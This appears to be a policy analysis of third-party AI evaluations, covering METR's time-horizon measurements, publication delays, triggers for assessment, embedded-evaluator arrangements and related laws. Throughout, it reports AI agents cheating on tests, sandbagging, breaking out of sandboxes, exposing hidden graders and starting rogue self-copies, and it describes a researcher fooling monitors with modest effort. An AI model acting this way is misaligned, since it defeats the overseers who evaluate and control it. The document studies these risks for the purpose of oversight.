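Saturation can mislead even when a model performs every task without cheating and to its full ability. Individual results can also be wrong if an agent cheats or a model recognises that it is being tested.

METR found that agents had cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on its long tasks. It also reported that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to do so. Overreaching here means knowingly going beyond what the user allowed, for instance by breaking out of the restricted environment the agent was supposed to work in.

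Undetected cheating is especially damaging on the hardest tasks in a suite, because agents are most likely to cheat on these tasks and they determine the longest horizons. In the invented example of 20 long tasks, one undetected cheat could reduce the number of failures from two to one, raising the horizon from about 230 hours to 570. Some of the tasks that METR changed or removed in January were ones that agents could easily cheat on.

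Catching an agent cheating on a task doesn't show whether the agent could have done the task properly. If METR counts the run as a failure, it may underestimate an agent that took a shortcut it didn't need. If METR discards the run, it has even fewer results on its longest tasks.

A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well or fail on purpose. Deliberate failure is harder to detect than cheating. An agent that tampers with a scoring program leaves evidence in the files, but one that gives up on purpose may look like it got stuck. Testers can look for odd patterns, such as a model solving hard problems but failing easy ones of the same kind. Such a pattern would not prove that the failure was deliberate, because agents sometimes fail easy tasks for other reasons.

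Harder tasks address saturation, but they don't stop models from cheating or recognising tests. They give an agent more reason to cheat, and a model can recognise a difficult test as readily as an easy one. Reading the model's reasoning is more useful, since the model may write that it plans to take a shortcut or suspects it is being tested. Anthropic gave METR access to this reasoning for Claude Mythos 5.1.

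Evidence gathered outside of tests also helps. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of propensity and to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. It drew on incidents that companies had published or privately reported, along with cheating in its own tasks. When an agent oversteps its instructions during a company's ordinary work, the incident shows how it behaves when it is not being tested. But METR can learn of such incidents only if the company notices them and chooses to report them.

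## The delay between a model and a published finding

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and its assessments of risk take months. The longest horizon doubles about every 110 days, so it grows by about 9% in two weeks and by almost half in two months. When a finding is published, it can therefore be right about the models METR tested but out of date for the models companies are using.

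### Where the time goes

Before elicitation, METR has to get access to the model. For an unreleased model, it has to set up access controls and debug an interface that may behave in unfamiliar ways. METR needs no permission to use a model with public weights, but it must find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, since METR's private tasks could otherwise leak.

METR's evaluation of a model takes one to two weeks. The runs would in theory take a day, but often the software breaks or a task needs repair, and METR has to restart. The checks for cheating and the human review come last. Faster computers would save little time, because most of it is spent on repairs and on people reading what the agent did.

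METR's policy is to publish a model's horizon once the model is public and METR can stand behind the estimate. Even a finished measurement of an internal model therefore normally stays private until the company releases the model.

Assessments of risk involve more steps because they draw on confidential information. The assessment window for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR then wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made small changes in response. METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed, and the week's notice accounts for only about a ninth of that time.

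A company can approve a report quickly even when it removes a lot. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment of the company's research pace, but METR still published it on 5 November, a week after it stopped gathering evidence. METR had started gathering evidence on 12 August, so the oldest evidence could have been 85 days old at publication.

When METR reviews a developer's own risk report, some of the delay comes before the review begins. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was dated 11 February 2026, six days after the model's release. METR (2026) received a revised version on 3 March and published its reviews of both versions on 12 March, 29 days after the original date. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a section of Anthropic's February risk report, took longer and came out on 8 May. METR sent Anthropic more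 than two dozen questions for that review and had to settle which of the non-public answers it could publish.

### From release to chart

The table compares the day a developer announced each model with the day METR added its horizon to the public chart.

| Model | Announced | Horizon published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
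| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 |

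The median wait is 31 days, well above the one to two weeks that METR gives as a minimum. There was no wait for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because METR had evaluated it before OpenAI released it, as METR reported that November. METR's progress report for June 2026 lists a similar evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Early access moves the work to before the release without shortening it. This helps customers and the public, but the company's own staff may have been using the model for weeks by then.

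The delays for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were among the longest, probably in part because METR was rebuilding its tests. METR released the enlarged test suite on 29 January 2026 and published both models' time horizons within a week.

A month is a large part of a model's time at the frontier. Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's newest Opus model for only 73 days before Opus 4.6 replaced it, and a third of that time had passed when METR published a time horizon for Opus 4.5.

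The median also makes the process look faster than it is, because it leaves out models without a horizon, which on 8 May 2026 included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. METR has limited capacity and gives priority to evaluations that people will use to judge the risks of autonomous AI. In October, Nguyen and Fithian wrote that the chart had ended with Claude Mythos in May. Kinniment and colleagues published the next set of horizons on 20 November, 196 days after the previous set. METR assessed particular models in between, but the chart showed nothing new.

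Even that update, which covered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was slightly behind. By 18 November Hong had tested the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on work at Epoch AI.

### How much horizons grow during a delay

If a finding describes the models of *n* days ago, and the longest horizon doubles every *d* days, then on trend the longest horizon has since grown by a factor of

2^(*n*/*d*)

The Frontier Risk Report came out 64 days after the period it covered ended. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 110 days, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 (2^(64/110)) in 64 days. So if the best agent in mid-March could do a 20-hour task half the time, an agent on that trend could do a 30-hour task half the time by 19 May.

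The delay keeps growing after publication. If someone opens the same report on 6 December 2026, 265 days have passed since the window closed, and the factor is about 5. The 20-hour task has grown to about 106 hours, or more than two and a half working weeks.

Anthropic's second risk report gives a third delay, of 113 days. It assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. Anthropic published it on 14 August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the next day. METR's review of the report's section on automated research followed on 5 November. The whole delay gives a factor of 2, which is the product of 1.2 for the 30 days Anthropic took to publish and 1.7 for the 83 days until METR's review.

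These factors depend on the doubling time, and more so for long delays than for short ones. A change of 10% in either direction, slightly more than ErnestScribbler found in any variation, gives a factor between 1.4 and 1.6 for the 64-day delay, but between 4.6 and 6.4 for the 265-day one. The choice of trend matters much more:

| Trend | Doubling time | After 64 days | After 113 days | After 265 days |
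|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, November 2026 figure | 110 days | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| METR's tasks, models since 2023 (January 2026 estimate) | 131 days | 1.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| METR's tasks, models since 2019 | 196 days | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Hacking tasks, AI Security Institute (December 2025) | about 8 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The factor of 5 may be wrong for a particular danger. For hacking, the British institute's estimate gives a factor of about 2, though that may be too low for the 2026 models. The formula can't be used for research judgement or for hiding from a monitor, because no one has established a doubling time for either. The Frontier Risk Report treats hiding from a monitor as more important than the ability to rewrite a program.

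Growth could also be faster than the table suggests. As Cotra emphasises, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so any fixed doubling time is a doubtful guide to internal models. Halving the doubling time from 110 days to 55 would square the growth factor, giving a factor of 4 over the 113-day delay and 28 over the 265-day delay. Public horizons have shown no such change, so these figures illustrate how much the formula depends on the assumed doubling time and shouldn't be used as a forecast.

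The formula also gives a smooth increase, while the actual horizon rises in steps. For the 73 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon of Anthropic's best public model stayed at 5 hours 20 minutes, then rose to about 12 hours on 5 February 2026. The formula gives a factor of 1.6 for those 73 days, which was too high on 4 February, when the horizon had not changed, and too low the next day, when it had grown by a factor of 2.2.

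Risk does not rise in proportion to an agent's time horizon, because it also depends on what the agent tends to do and on the checks around it, which a company can strengthen or drop on any of those 265 days. The calculation gives only a rough idea of how far the agents in use may have advanced beyond the ones METR tested.

### When METR revises a figure

Published figures can also change. On 20 February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March, it corrected a mistake in its statistics, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes.

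The mistake was in the program that fits the curve. It should have chosen the horizon and slope that made the agent's results most likely. METR explained later that month that the program also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, a technique called regularisation, which made the curves slightly too flat. The effect is largest for a strong model, because there are few tasks near its limit to constrain the curve. Suppose the data establish that an agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, but include few longer tasks. With the slope of 0.57 that GPT-5's figures imply, its success rate falls to 50% at 10.8 hours. If the slope is a tenth lower, it falls to 50% at 13 hours.

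The penalty shortened the horizons of weak models and lengthened those of the newest models, so the mistake made the trend look a little steeper than it was. Correcting it lowered some of the newest horizons by up to 20%.

The correction to Opus 4.6's time horizon was about as large as a month's growth at the current pace, which is small compared with the uncertainty METR had already published. But people had relied on the point estimate alone. *AGI Progress Journal* inferred from the 14.5-hour estimate that the doubling time had fallen to about 77 days and was still shrinking. It predicted that agents would pass 60 hours in July 2026, eight months before the date in the scenario *AI 2027*. The horizon that The Information reported in November, about a working week, is still short of 60 hours. The lower, corrected estimate would not have ruled out the prediction, and the larger error was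 to infer an acceleration from one very noisy estimate.

Old scores also change when METR replaces its tasks. In January 2026 the enlarged suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, as much as 70 days of growth would, while METR reported a rise of only 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. As a result, Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times. Someone who compared GPT-5's old score with Opus 4.5's new one would get a ratio of 2.3, which is higher than the ratio on either suite.

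METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to chance, and a smaller share to its new testing software. It keeps both sets of results online, so readers can avoid mixing them. But it did not retest some old models that had been far behind the frontier when they came out, because they were unlikely to affect the trend. That is reasonable for estimating a trend, but it leaves some models with a score only on the old scale. The November 2026 update also changed the tasks, so a rise between a figure from May and one from November may come partly from the change in tests.

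### What a faster assessment would lose

A tester gains little by rushing the measurement of a single time horizon. Horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks, and careful work often prevents larger errors. When METR changed the program that runs its agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third on the same tasks, equivalent to 47 days of growth. A tester who skipped elicitation to save a few days could easily get a less accurate result than one who took the full two weeks.

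Dropping the human review would also save time, but without it, undetected cheating would make the measured time horizon too long and poor elicitation would make it too short. Readers could not tell which error was larger, so they could not correct the estimate. Running each task fewer times would reduce accuracy less, because an agent usually gets the same result each time, but it would save very little time if the runs take only a day.

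Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and within nine days Hong had tested it at Epoch AI on the staff's own work. The test was quick because the model was public and the people who judged the output already knew the job. Employers can learn something useful about the newest models from the result. But the test has no human completion times, so it cannot produce a time horizon to compare with those of earlier models. It also provides no information about Anthropic's internal safeguards.

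METR has also worked faster by relying on the developer, as it did with Claude Mythos 5.1. This made its assessment less independent, which is a serious drawback for an outside assessor.

The case for speed is stronger for assessments that take months. In 64 days, the longest horizon grows by half at the trend rate, which is a larger change than most of the errors just described. Some of that time is also spent deciding what METR may publish, which doesn't make the measurements more accurate. The companies' comments did lead to some corrections in the Frontier Risk Report, but METR gave them only a week to comment.

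On the other hand, waiting can give an assessor more evidence. In its May review, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very low risk from automating research. Among other problems, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field of research. In February, METR would have had much less of this evidence and might well have disagreed.

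By the time METR published that answer, Opus 4.6 had been public for 92 days, and Anthropic had announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier. METR's finding was more reliable because of the delay, but it covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

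## What decides when an assessment takes place

An outside assessment can begin when a company is about to release a model, when a scheduled date arrives, or when a measurement passes an agreed level. An assessor already working inside the company can also start one when it sees a reason to. An upcoming release or a scheduled date prompted most published assessments. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside assessors the kind of access employees have, and in November OpenAI proposed limits tied to a measurement.

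### Before a release

A release is a natural time to test a model because many more people are about to use it, the company has settled on a final version, and anyone can ask afterwards whether an outsider tested it. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its release and published the evaluation on 26 June. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, another version described as "railfree", access to the model's unedited reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report.

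The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks it used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests that would score it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. An assessor working to a release date may therefore have to reach a conclusion before it has a usable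 measurement.

A test before release also comes too late for anything that happens while only the company's staff use the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to the model. An outside assessor who arrived shortly before release would have missed this period, and might well have used the same kinds of tests that had already missed these failures.

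Even a model's good behaviour can be hard to interpret at this point. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed the incidents and reported them. If a later model appears to misbehave less, it may be better behaved or may have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine which, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that much of the risk also depends on safeguards, including whether a company's monitors cover every place it runs a model and how staff respond to an alarm. An assessor cannot learn either by sending the model test questions.

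The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were also restrictive, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

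### On a fixed date

Anthropic dated its risk reports February and August 2026, and METR designed the exercise behind its Frontier Risk Report to be repeated periodically. A review on a fixed date can cover all of a company's models, including those it does not plan to sell, and the monitoring of those models. METR considers this much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessing a single model when it is publicly released. Repeating the same questions would also show whether a company's safeguards had kept up with its models.

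METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In May, the careers charity 80,000 Hours said in its video *Landmark new METR report* (2026) that it expected the second round to begin within a few months. On 5 December, METR's home page had neither a second company-wide report nor a notice that the work had started. The exercise may have begun in private, since METR keeps work on unreleased models confidential. The newer investigations on the home page concern Anthropic and OpenAI, so they don't update what METR found at Google and Meta.

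A fixed schedule delays reviews because companies don't time their models to it. If a model is equally likely to be ready at any time, it waits on average half the interval between reviews, and up to the whole interval if it just misses one. With reviews every six months, the average wait is three months, and the review itself takes more time. For example, in its work on Anthropic's August report, METR agreed in November that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this possibility too late for it to serve as an early warning.

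A schedule is also less firm if the agreement behind it lets companies withdraw. According to METR, any company in the pilot could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. All four stayed. But if a company can withdraw quietly when the results look bad, readers can't learn much from its absence from a later report. Requiring METR to name any company that withdraws would fix this, though it might discourage some companies from joining.

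### When a measurement passes a limit

If the aim is to test models when they have become more capable, it makes sense to time the tests by capability. The first company safety policies used computing power as a proxy for it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for them after a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase.

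A rule that calls for tests each time effective compute grows by a factor of *k* makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the tests are 12 × log(*k*)/log(*g*) months apart. At tenfold growth a year, OpenAI's rule would call for tests every 3.6 months, Anthropic's every 7.2 months and Google DeepMind's every 9.3 months. At hundredfold growth a year, these intervals would halve.

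Lawmakers also used computing power, mostly to decide which models a law covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws largely assume that models improve through larger pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

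In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measurement that is closer to what a model has learned. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the idea on 22 November, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took it up in a call for agreed limits that The Next Web reported on 30 November in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The measurement is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of *N* tokens,

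perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ))

Here each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all *N* tokens. If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, their product is 1/16. The perplexity is the fourth root of 16, which is 2, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible score.

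Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI measured GPT-3.5's loss on its internal source code at about 0.99, which is a perplexity of about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) restates the proposal that each company adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Someone would have to judge whether the company had reached that milestone, so each limit would determine when an assessment takes place.

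Perplexity has advantages for this purpose because a company can calculate it during pretraining, long before there is a product to test. Unlike computing power, it also improves when better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considered it a much better basis than compute for this reason, and Cotra, who called it a natural measure for setting limits.

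Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures and shared Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The biggest is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that GPT-4o's loss was roughly the same as o3's, although o3 scored 22 points higher. If these scores are on the same scale as the index METR used at Anthropic, 22 points is about a year and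 a half of progress at the pace before October 2025.

OpenAI's graph supports Kaplan on this point. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that the graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Yet the time horizon rose about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone. A rule that required a test only when perplexity fell would have missed most of this growth. It would have worked better in 2026, because OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. The shape of the graph is somewhat uncertain, since OpenAI acknowledges that it measured loss on only a small amount of held-out data.

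Kaplan also objects that a company could very easily game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains as capable. For example, the average loss per token depends on how text is split into tokens. If a model's total loss on a file of 200 tokens is 200, its average loss is 1. If the company splits text into longer pieces, so that the file has 160 tokens, and the model predicts the whole file equally well, the average rises to 1.25 and the model looks weaker. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem, but not others, such as a change in the training data.

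The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and according to 凤凰网 it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* roughly estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. It compares open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If that also held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress, and about half of the gains would require no assessment. Ivanov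 is not sure the result carries over, particularly if companies respond to a cap by putting more into the stages it does not cover.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what assessors worry about but much harder to measure. METR tried to measure the last of these at Anthropic, but it relied on confidential data and its result was still partly a guess. The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests, because Pachocki's proposal already allowed for other measurements. The harder problem for both is that a company would be measuring its own models and would have a commercial reason to report that it had not yet reached the limit.

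### Continuing access

An assessor inside the company can read records of earlier training, talk to researchers and notice a change as it happens, without waiting for a release, a set date or a reported number. METR researcher David Rein worked this way when he attacked Anthropic's monitoring system, playing an AI agent trying to escape notice. METR reports that Rein disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but that they would have caught him almost at once if they had also been reading his notes, which were similar to those an agent that plans in writing would leave. Testing the model alone could not have established either finding.

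Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a six-member METR team employee-like access. It compares the team to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and weaker rights to publish.

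These terms were clearly better than earlier ones. Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had agreed to write before the new arrangement. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions and METR kept all its conclusions, but readers' only protection was METR's decision to disclose that Anthropic had a veto.

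On 14 October, METR published its approach to risk assessment, in which it asks for the right to tell readers whether a company removed anything and whether a conclusion depended heavily on what was removed. METR invoked that right in its November assessment of Anthropic's research pace. Also on 14 October, METR proposed control assessments, which examine whether a company's monitoring would catch an agent that tried to do harm. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to one.

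OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. The table lists these terms alongside Anthropic's. The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other assessors.

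| Assessor and company | What it examines | Planned length | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Continuing | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developer's controls, in training, tests and internal use | Four months, six people | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
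| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Two assessments | OpenAI can redact and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | No stated end | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some become public |

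Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report which requests it made and which OpenAI refused. Both arrangements leave OpenAI in control of the information but make it awkward for the company to refuse without a good reason.

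Mowshowitz argues that the programme falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised on 12 September. Transluce confirms this for its own pilot, describing its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. So far, the six-week pilot is closer to a scheduled review than to continuing access, though Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with deeper access.

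### Whether closeness weakens independence

An assessor who works in a company's offices and needs its permission to stay has reason to soften criticism of it. METR disclosed in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for strong relationships with companies affected its decisions. It objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes held back an unflattering claim. METR was working with four companies at once, and a team based at only one may feel this pressure more strongly.

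METR defends its omissions by saying it left out only claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. That rule is reasonable, but outsiders have to trust METR to apply it fairly. Formal rules can help with more obvious conflicts of interest. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and the use of equipment and office space. But OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate concerns, but a company could use the same power to avoid its toughest critics.

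Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. OpenAI's researchers are the main readers of its findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but that is different from checking OpenAI's claims for the public.

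Published evidence is the best protection against a lenient assessor. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that assessors should share as much of the data behind their conclusions as they can, so that other scientists can form their own view. Outsiders could then recognise a weak investigation, and a company would gain less from choosing a lenient assessor. The argument is convincing, but assessors with the deepest access can also face the heaviest redactions, as METR did at Anthropic.

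An assessor outside the company depends on whatever the company chooses to send, so keeping a distance would not solve the problem. A second team with the same access would be a better remedy, at OpenAI as at Anthropic. OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different things, so their reports may cover many topics without any assessor checking another's conclusions.

Assessors also disagree about how to use their access, and this affects how often they can report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then verify or falsify. One claim in its pilot is that models have not attempted to subvert controls during internal use. Cotra thinks the companies' current claims are too vague and incomplete for this, and wants assessors to investigate more openly, as scientists do.

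Both approaches seem necessary, at different times. A fixed claim is easier to check again after each new model, because the assessor already has the question and much of the method. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. But an assessor who only checks a company's claims can miss a danger that the company never thought to mention.

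### What laws and pledges require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter of July 2025 commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model with systemic risk on the European market, and to lighter tests during development, at points they define themselves, for instance by time, computing power or stage of training. They must update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one they have already assessed. The Code also calls for independent external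 evaluators, unless the model counts as similarly safe or the company searches and finds nobody qualified.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to internal use more directly. A large developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and review its safety framework at least once a year. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The developer must disclose how far it used third parties in its assessments, but the law does not require it to use any.

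Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Anthropic describes its pledge as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. Neither deadline covers when a first audit must be finished or how often the auditors must return.

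### A stronger model a week after a review

Suppose an assessor stops gathering evidence at a company on 1 March. On 8 March the company finishes a much stronger model, with all the improvement coming from reinforcement learning. Its staff start using the model that day for coding and research. The company plans to release it on 31 May, and the next scheduled review begins on 1 September.

If a release prompts the test, an assessor who gets access two weeks beforehand starts on 17 May, after the staff have used the model for ten weeks. If the company keeps the model for itself, no test takes place. The scheduled review comes later than a test before release would, 25 weeks after the model was finished. In the meantime, the company may publish the March review, which would be accurate about the older models and could easily reassure people about the new one. Reviews every three months would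 shorten the gap to 12 weeks but take up far more of the assessor's time.

A limit on perplexity would not help here, because pretraining had not changed. If the improvement had come from pretraining, the limit would have given the earliest warning, perhaps before the assessor finished in March. Kaplan's additional measures could detect the improvement in either case, if the company ran them on 8 March and told someone the result.

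An assessor with continuing access would probably know about the model before it was finished, but the contract would determine whether the public benefited. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, so it would not cover a model from another run. Transluce could not publish results about a model that OpenAI used only internally, although its full findings would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could then press the company to act, but the public would still have only the March review.

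The assessor could correct that impression without another two months of work. It could publish a single sentence saying that the company now uses a much more capable model than those reviewed, and that the review's conclusions may no longer hold. This notice would reveal very little about how the company built the model. But METR's strictest confidentiality rules cover even the existence of an unreleased model, so an assessor would need to get the right to publish the notice before the review began.

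## What a past assessment shows about present risk

An old finding can support a conclusion about the models a company uses today only when combined with assumptions about what has happened since. METR's Frontier Risk Report is a good example because METR clearly dated its finding and predicted that it would not hold for long.

### What METR found in March

METR wanted to know whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026 could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent with access to a company's computing cluster might start extra copies of itself to work on something nobody had asked for.

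METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

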